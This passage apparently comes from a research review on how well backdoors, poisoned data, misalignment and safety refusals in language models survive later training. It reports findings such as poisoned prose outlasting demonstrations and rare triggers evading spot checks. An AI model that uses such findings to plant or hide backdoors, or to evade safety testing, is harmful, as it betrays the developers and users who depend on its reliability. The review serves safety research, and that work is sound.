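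In a related experiment, the researchers took a copy of Pythia from near the end of its pretraining, trained it on five batches of poisoned samples, and then finished the original pretraining schedule on clean data. The trigger's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more training than the last. For example, if the rate fell 10 points by step 10, it would fall another 10 by step 100 and another 10 by step 1,000.

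At the same time, the backdoor became more precise. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch to German too. Clean training corrected this quickly, long before the response to the real trigger had faded. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*, although here nobody was looking for the backdoor.

These tests are short compared with real pretraining. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,700 steps come to about 3.6 billion. Pythia's pretraining lasted 143,000 steps, so a backdoor planted at the halfway point would have to survive about 72,000 more. The experiment doesn't show whether the decay would level off or continue over that time.

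Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also found that clean data barely affects how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. The two results probably differ because of the order of the data. When the poison is scattered at random, new poisoned examples keep restoring the trigger's effect as clean ones weaken it, which can't happen when all the poison comes first.

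Another method is counter-training, which uses German questions with English answers to discourage the model from writing in German. About 100 of these examples brought the success rate in GPT-3.5 below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 of them removed nearly all of the behaviour. A developer could use this method without knowing the trigger, but would have to know which behaviour to look for.

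### Backdoors in agents

Two studies from 2026 followed backdoors through the post-training that turns a language model into an agent. Zhan and colleagues considered a developer who downloads a model that someone has already tampered with, while Hu and colleagues considered an outsider who can only add text to the pretraining data.

Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same programming task twice, once with the trigger and followed by a harmful command, and once without the trigger and followed by a normal action. They then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on successful programming work and trained them for another 150 steps with reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems.

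| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the loss came from fine-tuning. The rate rose and fell during it, and further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight model on the same data reduced the rate, but not to zero. The models never issued the command on the 100 test inputs that lacked a trigger.

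Reinforcement learning changed the rates by at most one percentage point, well within the error of a test with 100 inputs. In a second test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, which could also be chance with so few inputs. An earlier study by Boisvert and colleagues (2025), which Zhan and colleagues cite, also found that this kind of reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left a backdoor almost unchanged.

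A plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. If the trigger never comes up in the training tasks, the model never issues the harmful command, so the reward never penalises it. However, the comparison between the two stages isn't entirely fair, because fine-tuning lasted twenty times as many steps and what remained after it had been the hardest to remove.

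Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poisoned. They then trained each model further with five passes over about 144,000 clean fine-tuning examples, preference training on safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 computer tasks. They compared two types of trigger. One was a kind of ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

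After all of this, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% of those with the rare one. In a single try, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

The two ways of counting reveal something about the rare trigger. If it had worked with the same 1.8% probability on every prompt, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries would be

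1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%.

The actual figure was only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small share of the prompts, where the trigger worked fairly often. It rarely worked on the rest. A developer who tried a few prompts once each could easily miss the trigger.

Clean fine-tuning did not measurably weaken this backdoor. The ordinary trigger's success rate over 32 tries rose from 30.2% straight after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which allowed the planted behaviour to appear. The rate was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

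The backdoor worked much less often with less poisoned data. At the lowest rate tested with the rare trigger in this model, 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, it worked at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. Across all tries, it worked in 0.07% of answers, or about 22 of 32,000. The backdoor had not entirely disappeared, but a single training run gives little idea of how strong it would usually be with this much poisoned data.

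### Twenty-three examples that faded and ten that lasted

Neither of the agent studies used only a few examples. Two other studies from 2026 did, and they reached opposite results.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They altered between 0.5% and 2% of these refusals, or about 23 to 90 examples, to make the model comply when a certain phrase was present. With 90 altered examples, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time. Its success rate fell to nearly zero at every model size after clean preference training, both with direct preference optimisation and with the older method that uses a separate reward model. Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated.

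In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) took a set of 1,000 examples that taught models to reason step by step and altered the reasoning in 10 of them, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. In one version, the ten were chemistry problems that didn't ask for a recommendation, and the altered reasoning included favourable mentions of an invented textbook. After three epochs of training, a model with 14 billion weights recommended that book in about 79% of its answers to questions about how to study organic chemistry, but never in answers about other subjects.

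A subject triggers this backdoor, not a planted phrase, and the model had to carry what it learned from solving problems over to giving advice. The backdoor still lasted through further training. When Chaudhari and colleagues trained one such model for three more epochs on an equally large set of clean reasoning examples, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 81% to 80%. In a model with 3 billion weights, two epochs of preference training on 10,000 mathematics examples reduced the success rate from 60% to 51%. That model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%, so some of the backdoor's decline may reflect general damage to the model.

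This is probably the best evidence so far that what a model learns from very few distinct examples can survive later training. But the later training was fairly modest, and recommending a book is a much milder behaviour than helping with a harmful request.

| Study | How the backdoor was planted | Later training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a large dataset | Three kinds of safety training | Backdoors largely survived |
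| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Fine-tuning, 100,000 to 470,000 examples | Fine-tuning on ordinary or pirate answers | 100% before, then anything from no change to complete removal |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Continued pretraining | At least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining | Near 100%, then a slow and uneven fall |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Fine-tuning, poison placed first | 100,000 clean examples | Near zero after |
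| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 2,345 pairs | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100%, then 7% to 20%, then 7% to 20% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 100 million tokens | Full agent post-training | 92.7% or 10.5% in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest rate for the rare trigger | Pretraining, 500,000 tokens | Full agent post-training | 1.4% in 32 tries |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning, about 23 to 90 examples | Preference training on safety | Over 90% with 90 examples, then near zero |
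| Chaudhari and colleagues, 14 billion weights | Fine-tuning, 10 examples | Fine-tuning on clean reasoning | 81%, then 80% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, 3 billion weights | Fine-tuning, 10 examples | Preference training on mathematics | 60%, then 51% |

### Why the results differ

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining, and it survived preference training. Sanderson and colleagues planted theirs during fine-tuning, and it did not survive. Pretraining may plant a behaviour more deeply than fine-tuning does, but the amount of poison could explain the difference just as well, since the first backdoor involved 100 million poisoned tokens and the second at most 90 examples. No study here planted the same behaviour with the same amount of data at both stages.

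Other results count against this explanation. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted several behaviours during pretraining and found that gibberish survived later training, while compliance with harmful requests mostly did not. *Sleeper Agents* planted backdoors by fine-tuning, and these also survived later training.

The form of the poisoned documents may matter more. Hu and colleagues wrote some as sample conversations in which the trigger appeared and the assistant issued the command. Others, such as manuals and forum answers, stated the rule in ordinary prose. In the largest model, the documents that stated the rule led to final success rates of 92.7% and 10.5% for the two triggers, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for the sample conversations.

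Their explanation is that demonstrations teach a response, which later conversations can easily overwrite, whereas prose teaches something more like a fact. Clean post-training shows the model how to use a computer but never contradicts that fact, so the model can still act on it. The idea is appealing, and the altered reasoning in Chaudhari and colleagues' work might have survived for a similar reason.

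But the demonstrations hardly worked at any stage, even straight after pretraining, so they may never have created a usable backdoor for later training to overwrite. The prose documents also came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so variety could explain part of the difference.

Model size doesn't consistently predict whether a backdoor survives, either. In Hu and colleagues' study, larger models ended with higher success rates, either because they kept the association better, as the researchers suggest, or because they had learned it better to begin with. Zhan and colleagues found no clear trend, but their largest model is a poor test because planting the backdoor damaged it badly, cutting the share of a set of programming tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor faded at every size they tried.

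Initial strength also matters, but it is hard to measure when success rates are near 100%. Suppose one model gives the planted response to its trigger with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.9999. A test with 100 inputs would barely distinguish them, but their log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], are 4.6 and 9.2. If clean training lowers both log-odds by 6, the first model's success rate falls to about 20% and the second's to about 96%. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that stronger backdoors survive fine-tuning better.

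Strength can't explain Chaudhari and colleagues' result, though, because their success rate started at only 81% and still hardly changed. The clean examples must have put very little pressure on the behaviour, which suggests that the content of the later training matters a great deal.

By the gradient rule, a clean training step weakens a backdoor only if its gradient opposes the backdoor's. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to last when their gradients conflicted less with those of the clean data. Their clean data used the same kind of programming task as the backdoor, which may be why fine-tuning removed so much of the backdoor. Reasoning examples from other fields have little to do with recommending a chemistry textbook, so training on them may do less to weaken that behavior.

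The same idea could explain why pirate answers worked better than ordinary ones. A model with a backdoor already gives ordinary helpful answers when there is no trigger, so training on more of them produces small gradients and changes little. To answer like a pirate, the model has to change how it responds to every request, and the replicators suspect that this change carries over to requests with the trigger.

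The clearest comparison comes from two studies that used preference data from the same source, human judgements about harmless answers that Anthropic released in 2022. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, which these judgements discourage, and it almost disappeared. Hu and colleagues' backdoor made an agent issue a harmful command during routine computer work, which the judgements don't cover, and its success rate only fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. The studies differ in too many other ways to be a controlled test, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence.

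If overlap matters most, ordinary safety training will tend to remove the backdoors that most resemble the misbehaviour developers already look for, and do less against those that involve something they never thought to include.

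## How easily are broad dispositions reversed?

A backdoor can survive later training because ordinary data seldom contains its trigger, but a broad disposition lacks that protection. If a model is hostile in most conversations, almost any later training on polite conversation works against that hostility. We might therefore expect broad dispositions to be easy to reverse, including the good ones that developers want to keep.

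### Re-aligning GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how easily they could reverse the broad misalignment that GPT-4o developed after training on 6,000 insecure programs. They fine-tuned the misaligned model again, four examples at a time, on either secure code, which directly opposes the earlier training, or correct health advice, which is unrelated to code.

After 35 steps of training on secure code, only 0.1% of answers (one ambiguous case) were misaligned. With health advice, the figure was 0.5%. The paper is inconsistent about how many examples this took. Its text gives 120, its summary table gives 200, and 35 batches of four would be 140, though all three are far below 6,000.

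The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some remained above their original level after 180 steps, or about 720 examples. The model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the same field as the harmful training reverses it more effectively, while unrelated data mainly stops the misalignment from spreading. This fits the finding that misalignment can depend on context. A model retrained on health advice could behave well in conversation but still write insecure code.

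Harmless data doesn't always help. A version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made this fault worse. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to the kind of misalignment they studied.

### Repair with a single refusal

Zhang et al. went further and used a single example to restore safeguards. They first fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful questions and answers. They then trained each damaged model for ten passes on one exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant briefly refuses. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models complied with.

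| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After the single refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The amount of harmful training made little difference. After 1,000 harmful examples, the same refusal still brought Llama back to 0.0%. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes. The repair also barely affected useful skills. When the harmful examples were mixed with training on database queries, Llama's score on those queries was 97.3 before the repair and 97.1 after it.

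Finding the example took more data than using it. Zhang et al. searched 256 refusals for one that would make the repaired model respond to harmful requests like the original model, and to ordinary tasks like the fine-tuned one. In simplified form, they minimised

D(original, repaired) on harmful requests + D(fine-tuned, repaired) on ordinary tasks,

where D measures how far apart two models' predictions are.

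The search may not have been necessary, however. In Llama 2, each of three general refusals reduced compliance from 95.2% to 0.3% or less. Refusals about one kind of harm were less reliable: compliance was 0.6% after an example about illegal activity and 16.4% after one about malware. In one exchange from another dataset, a user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. Even this exchange reduced compliance to 0.0% in both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Such an exchange seems unlikely to teach a model what to refuse, so the models must have kept most of that knowledge through the harmful fine-tuning.

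The repair also worked on backdoored models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The refusal used for the repair didn't contain the trigger, yet the attack success rate with the trigger fell from 92.7% to 0.0% in Llama, from 82.4% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 92.7% to 10.6% in Qwen. Other backdoors have survived much longer training, but a refusal directly opposes this one, and the behaviour wasn't well hidden. Before the repair, Qwen complied with 58.2% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so its backdoor was partly a general loss of safeguards.

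Zhang et al. fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, and compliance fell from 96.4% to 0.0%. Ten is still very few examples for a repair, but the result doesn't show that one would be enough for that model.

### What the gradients explain

Zhang et al. argue that one refusal is enough because the gradient for refusing is low-rank and opposes the gradient from harmful data. They split the gradient into independent directions with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … , as Li and Gu did for the payphone problem, and calculated how much of it lies in the strongest k directions:

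(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

In four models, whose weight matrices have thousands of possible directions, the share for k = 20 was between 0.86 and 0.95. Adding about 20 of these directions to a damaged model's weights restored most of its safety without further training.

The low rank by itself is weak evidence, because each token in a text contributes one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a short exchange on any subject can produce only a limited number of directions. The overlap between refusals is more informative. The directions from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 (where 1 is complete overlap) with those from the average of all 256 refusals, so a single refusal pushes the model in much the same way as the whole set.

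If refusals and harmful answers also have opposite gradients, the gradient rule would explain why a few training steps on one undo the other. Zhang et al. state that these gradients are nearly opposite, which is plausible, but don't report measuring them.

They also prove a limit on how many steps the repair needs. Under their assumptions, the number grows no faster than

r × (ℓ/μ) × log[(L₀ − L*) / ε].

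Here L₀ is the starting loss, L* is the lowest possible loss, and ε is the remaining gap we are willing to accept. ℓ is the largest curvature of the loss, and r is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves. The constant μ describes how strongly the loss slopes towards its minimum. The number of weights doesn't appear, which fits the similar recovery times of small and large models. However, L is the loss on the one refusal, so the theorem helps to explain why a model learns that exchange quickly but doesn't explain why it then refuses thousands of other requests.

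Zhang et al. tested the repaired models on general knowledge, conversation and several tasks, but not on a benchmark for over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The repaired models complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals did, so they may have become more cautious in general. When the researchers added the refusal directions at more than 1.2 times the normal strength, the model did start to reject harmless requests.

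They also didn't train the repaired models any further, so we don't know how long the repair lasts. It may not last, since they found that fine-tuning the original Llama model on harmless database queries alone raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 18.5%.

A single refusal probably does much less when a developer mixes it into a larger dataset. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a varying number of safety examples. Attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time with 50 random safety examples, 14.4% with 250 and 8.7% with 500. Choosing clear refusals from many categories of harm helped, but it still took hundreds of examples.

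One reason for the difference is that Zhang et al. trained on the refusal last and by itself, so no other data counteracted it. Another may be the starting model. Llama 2 7B is the name of the pretrained version, so Pham and colleagues' model may have had no earlier safety training to recover. If so, the two results are compatible, because one example could be enough to restore a disposition from earlier training but far from enough to create a new one.

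### Driving a model back and forth

If a model is so easy to re-align, it might be just as easy to misalign again. Rao and colleagues tested this with 6,000 financial questions, each paired with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard misalignment questions.

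Initially, about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

The paper is not entirely clear about how much the length difference explained. According to its abstract, rapid re-alignment largely disappeared once the lengths matched. The main text still reports rapid re-alignment with matched lengths, and the clearer difference is that the model no longer seemed to resist a second misalignment. On either account, the seemingly permanent cure was an artefact of the data.

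Rao and colleagues don't explain why length had this effect. The model may have learned to associate safe advice with long answers and risky advice with short ones. Later risky examples would then have changed mainly its short answers, and a test that prompted long answers would have missed the change.

The OpenAI experiment could have a similar problem, at least for health advice, which differs from insecure code in much more than correctness. The secure code is a better comparison because it answered the same kind of request. But Wang and colleagues didn't try to misalign the repaired model again, so their results don't show whether the repair made that harder.

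### Why refusals are easy to lose

Good dispositions can be fragile too. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to how developers teach models to refuse. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same five words, while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of answers. The researchers argue that these refusals are outliers, unlike the model's normal language and only loosely related to what the user asked.

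To test the idea, they fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, irrelevant sentence. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for new harmful requests. In the model's output layer, the gradient from a fixed refusal was about eight times as large as the gradient from a natural answer that explained what was wrong with the particular request. A model seems to learn a stock refusal much as it learns any other stock phrase.

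The researchers then compared how long the two kinds of answer lasted. They trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after that second stage.

| Model | Taught with fixed refusals | Taught with natural answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3%, then 74.8% | 28.8%, then 58.7% |
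| Mistral-7B | 23.9%, then 86.5% | 10.5%, then 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9%, then 79.8% | 35.1%, then 60.6% |

All three models ended up safer after natural answers than after fixed refusals, but much of that advantage was already there before the ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen, the share of harmful answers rose slightly more after natural answers (30 points) than after fixed refusals (26 points). Only Llama clearly lost safety more slowly after natural answers. At the end, 59% to 70% of answers were harmful, so none of the models kept its safety training in any useful sense.

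Preference training made models less harmful at first, but not always after later fine-tuning. One Mistral model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.1% after standard preference training to 75.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the preference pairs favoured natural answers, the rate rose from 0.2% to 71.3%.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also measured how unusual the safe answers were, using their perplexity under the original model. Models tended to lose more safety when the answers they had learned were more unusual. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each setting, but only 0.28 across all settings. Unfamiliar wording is probably one cause of fragility, but not the main one.

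On this account, the single-refusal repair seems less secure, because Zhang et al. used a stock refusal, which a model can quickly learn and may also lose.

### Safety training that lasted

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, got a much more encouraging result with agents, using 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. A careful agent asks for it instead of guessing. Another model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety, and separately for helpfulness.

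The four open models in the main experiment scored poorly on safety at first, because they usually acted at the first opportunity. Plaut trained them on preference pairs that favoured safer attempts, and then on pairs that favoured more helpful ones. To measure how much of the first stage survived, Plaut calculated

(S_both − S_helpful) / (S_safe − S_helpful),

where each S is a safety score, after both stages, helpfulness training alone or safety training alone. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training undid the whole gain, and 1 means that it undid none of it. The average was 0.84, with individual models between 0.64 and 1.05. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training.

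The helpfulness training may have been weak. Plaut doubts this but hasn't ruled it out. The original models already scored between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness, so the training had limited room to improve them. Plaut also suggests that a safety-trained agent may already be close to the most helpful behaviour it can easily reach, in which case further helpfulness training would do little to make it less cautious.

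The kind of safety also matters. These agents learned to check facts and ask questions rather than to give a stock refusal, and checking and asking may be closer to what the models already did in other situations. However, across all the training runs, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness, and the relationship accounted for 77% of the variation.

### Starting in pretraining

Developers can also try to establish a good disposition before post-training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of invented documents, such as news stories and research papers, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Another model received a similar amount of text about AI systems behaving badly.

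They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. An ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The invented documents covered situations similar to those in the test, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions from sources that the researchers had held back.

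The difference remained after post-training, in which all the models went through two passes over about 2.15 million conversations and then preference training on 270,000 pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. The models were choosing between two written options, so these results may not predict how an agent would act.

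The bad disposition did not last in the same way. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51% before post-training, but afterwards the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained without them. This may be because more examples of bad behaviour in pretraining made it easier to identify and suppress in post-training.

The behaviour may not have to start early, since adding the good documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The amount of material may matter more than its timing, since the model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of it, far more than a few examples.

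Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared durability more directly, using two models with 1.7 billion weights each. One had been pretrained on text rewritten to be safer. Both received the same safety post-training, then one epoch of fine-tuning on school mathematics. The fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.8% in the safety-pretrained model, and from 2.6% to 14.2% in the ordinary one.

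The safety-pretrained model was also much less capable, averaging 27.4% on four tests of general ability, compared with 48.0% for the other model. On one of these, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 26.6%, barely above guessing. Some of its apparent safety could therefore come from being unable to give useful answers to harmful requests.

Another experiment by Shang and colleagues makes that explanation less likely. They used the safety-pretrained model as a teacher for the ordinary one. The teacher corrected the student's own answers token by token, much as in Li and Gu's method. The student kept its general ability, at 48.2%, and its attack success rate rose only from 0.2% to 5.2% after the mathematics training. When the student learned from the teacher's answers instead, it began just as safe, but its attack success rate rose to 15.5%. So a model can gain some of this durability without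 safety pretraining, and two models that look equally safe can differ greatly in how safe they stay after further training.

When Shang and colleagues replaced a fifth or more of the mathematics data with harmful examples, however, the student did no better than a model with ordinary safety post-training. The safety-pretrained teacher did better, but it still gave harmful answers 40.8% of the time when two-fifths of the data was replaced.

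### Do models spring back to their pretrained behaviour?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general explanation for results like these in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They claim that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂, and a little new data then disturbs it. Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to its size:

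|D₁| × change₁ ≈ |D₂| × change₂.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the model's fit to the alignment data changes 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues also predict a rebound, in which more strongly aligned models return faster to their pretrained behaviour. According to the summary of the evidence in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models trained on more aligned data performed better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad data. We would see the same pattern if their scores simply had further to fall. Ji and colleagues report that the decline slows sharply near the pretrained behaviour. This is better evidence of a return to it, although the decline could also slow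 because scores near the bottom of the scale have little room left to fall.

A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes the model trains on all the data together, regardless of order. In real training, order can matter a great deal, as it did for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict what a short final round of training will do.

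Several results are also hard to explain as a simple return to pretraining. Plaut's agents were careless before safety training, and later training for helpfulness reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. Tice and colleagues' model with extra bad examples in pretraining ended up better than the ordinary one. When harmless data re-aligned GPT-4o, the model went back to behaving like the post-trained assistant, not like a pretrained text predictor.

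### Easily made, easily unmade?

This evidence could mean that a change made by a few examples is as easy to reverse as it is to make. The strongest support comes from safeguards, which Microsoft weakened with a single prompt and Zhang et al. restored with a single refusal. Rao and colleagues' cycles suggest the same about misalignment.

But the number of examples that produced a change is a poor predictor of how easily the change can be reversed. Training on one refusal repaired Llama as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100. Among backdoors, the one Chaudhari and colleagues created with ten examples outlasted the one Sanderson and colleagues created with 90.

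An alternative that explains more is that a behaviour's durability depends on how much the model's earlier training supports it. A damaged assistant can recover its refusals from one example because it has already learned from many thousands of them, and a disposition that began in pretraining can last through millions of later conversations. This would also explain why it takes thousands of examples of insecure code to misalign GPT-4o, but only one or two hundred examples to repair it.

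Still, earlier support can't be the whole explanation. Plaut's agents kept a caution they had rarely shown before, and Shang and colleagues made safety last longer by changing how the student learned it. How long a disposition lasts also depends on what the later training rewards, as it does for backdoors.

No experiment here separates these influences cleanly. Tice and colleagues' models would be a good place to start, because they differ mainly in the text about AI in their pretraining data. Researchers could teach each model the same new disposition with the same ten examples, check that it was equally strong in all of them, and then give them identical clean training. If the number of examples matters more, the disposition should fade at the same rate in every model. If support from pretraining matters more, the disposition should last longest in the model whose pretraining favoured it.

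## Does later training erase a disposition or only hide it?

Later training can reduce the rate of a behaviour to zero either by removing the tendency from the model's weights or by leaving it there and making it less likely to appear. A developer needs to know which has happened, because a hidden tendency might return in an unusual conversation or after further fine-tuning.

### Why a rate of zero is not enough

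If none of a model's 800 test answers is hostile, its true rate of hostile answers could still be as high as about 0.37%. A service that gives a million answers a day might then produce 3,700 hostile ones.

A larger test would help only if it included prompts that set off the behaviour. A backdoored model can pass any number of tests that leave out its trigger, and in *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sometimes made the misbehaviour harder to find without removing it. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (January 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved that no test of a model's answers can guarantee good behaviour after one more gradient step. They also trained models that passed standard safety tests but answered harmful requests after a single step on harmless data.

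Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal for facts. They study unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. Suppose the fact is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed it if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the true year been the other one. In symbols,

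I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

The same idea works for a disposition. Later training has erased it if no test could distinguish the repaired model from one that had the same later training but never saw the bad examples. Nobody can check every possible test, so researchers rely on four indirect measures:

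- **Speed of relearning:** how much training brings the behaviour back, compared with a model that never had it.
- **Return in the original context:** whether prompts that resemble the original training data bring it back.
- **Return after unrelated training:** whether further training on something else brings it back.
- **Internal traces:** whether the model's weights or activations still differ in ways linked to the behaviour.

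### Comparing relearning curves

Relearning speed means little without a control model for comparison, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer has three copies of an assistant and trains two of them, models A and B, on hostile answers. The third copy is the control. All three then receive the same harmless training, after which A and B stop giving hostile answers. The developer now trains all three on the same hostile examples.

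| Steps of hostile training | Control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 23% | 23% |
| 30 | 3.9% | 69% | 94% |
| 40 | 23% | 94% | 99.9% |

Before this training, a test of 100 answers would find no hostile ones from Model A more than half the time, so all three models could pass. After 20 steps, A and B are both hostile 23% of the time. Model A learns at the same speed as the control (the log-odds of a hostile answer rise by 0.2 per step) but started 20 steps ahead, so it had kept some of the tendency itself. Model B started level with the control but learns twice as fast, so it had kept something that makes the tendency easier to learn. If the harmless training had erased the disposition, both curves would match the control's.

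The control also needs the harmless training, because ordinary fine-tuning alone can make a model easier to misalign. The datasets must also match in superficial features such as answer length, which at first misled Rao and colleagues.

Something like Model B's faster learning does occur. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) taught models a behaviour, weakened it with other fine-tuning and then taught it again. In experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment, the models learned the behaviour faster the second time, an effect the paper calls rehearsal priming.

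Their explanation is that two models can show a behaviour equally often and still differ in how they would express it. In the simplest version of their theory, training on an answer that begins with the word w strengthens a behaviour in proportion to

S(1 − S) × [p₊(w) − p₋(w)].

Here S is the share of answers that show the behaviour, p₊(w) is how often those answers begin with w, and p₋(w) is how often the other answers do. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmful requests, and 20% of its refusals begin with "Sorry". After safety training and later erosion it again refuses 5%, but now 90% of its refusals begin that way. If its other answers never begin with "Sorry" at either stage, one more example beginning with "Sorry" has 4.5 times the effect it would have had originally, although a test of the model's refusal rate would give the same score both times.

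The theory also includes an opposing "rebound force", which makes a strongly aligned or misaligned model easier to push back, especially if its answers vary little. The theory assumes that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. The behaviour that returned faster in these experiments was mainly good. However, the mathematics does not depend on whether the behaviour is good, so a bad disposition should leave the same kind of trace.

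Repeatedly reversing a model's training can also make the model harder to change. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes five rounds of misaligning and re-aligning Llama 3.1. When both directions used the same data, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, each misalignment left the model less unsafe than the previous one had, and each re-alignment left it more unsafe, until the scores settled. Its general ability also declined modestly. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a disposition was erased, because the model may have become harder to train.

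### Unlearned knowledge often comes back

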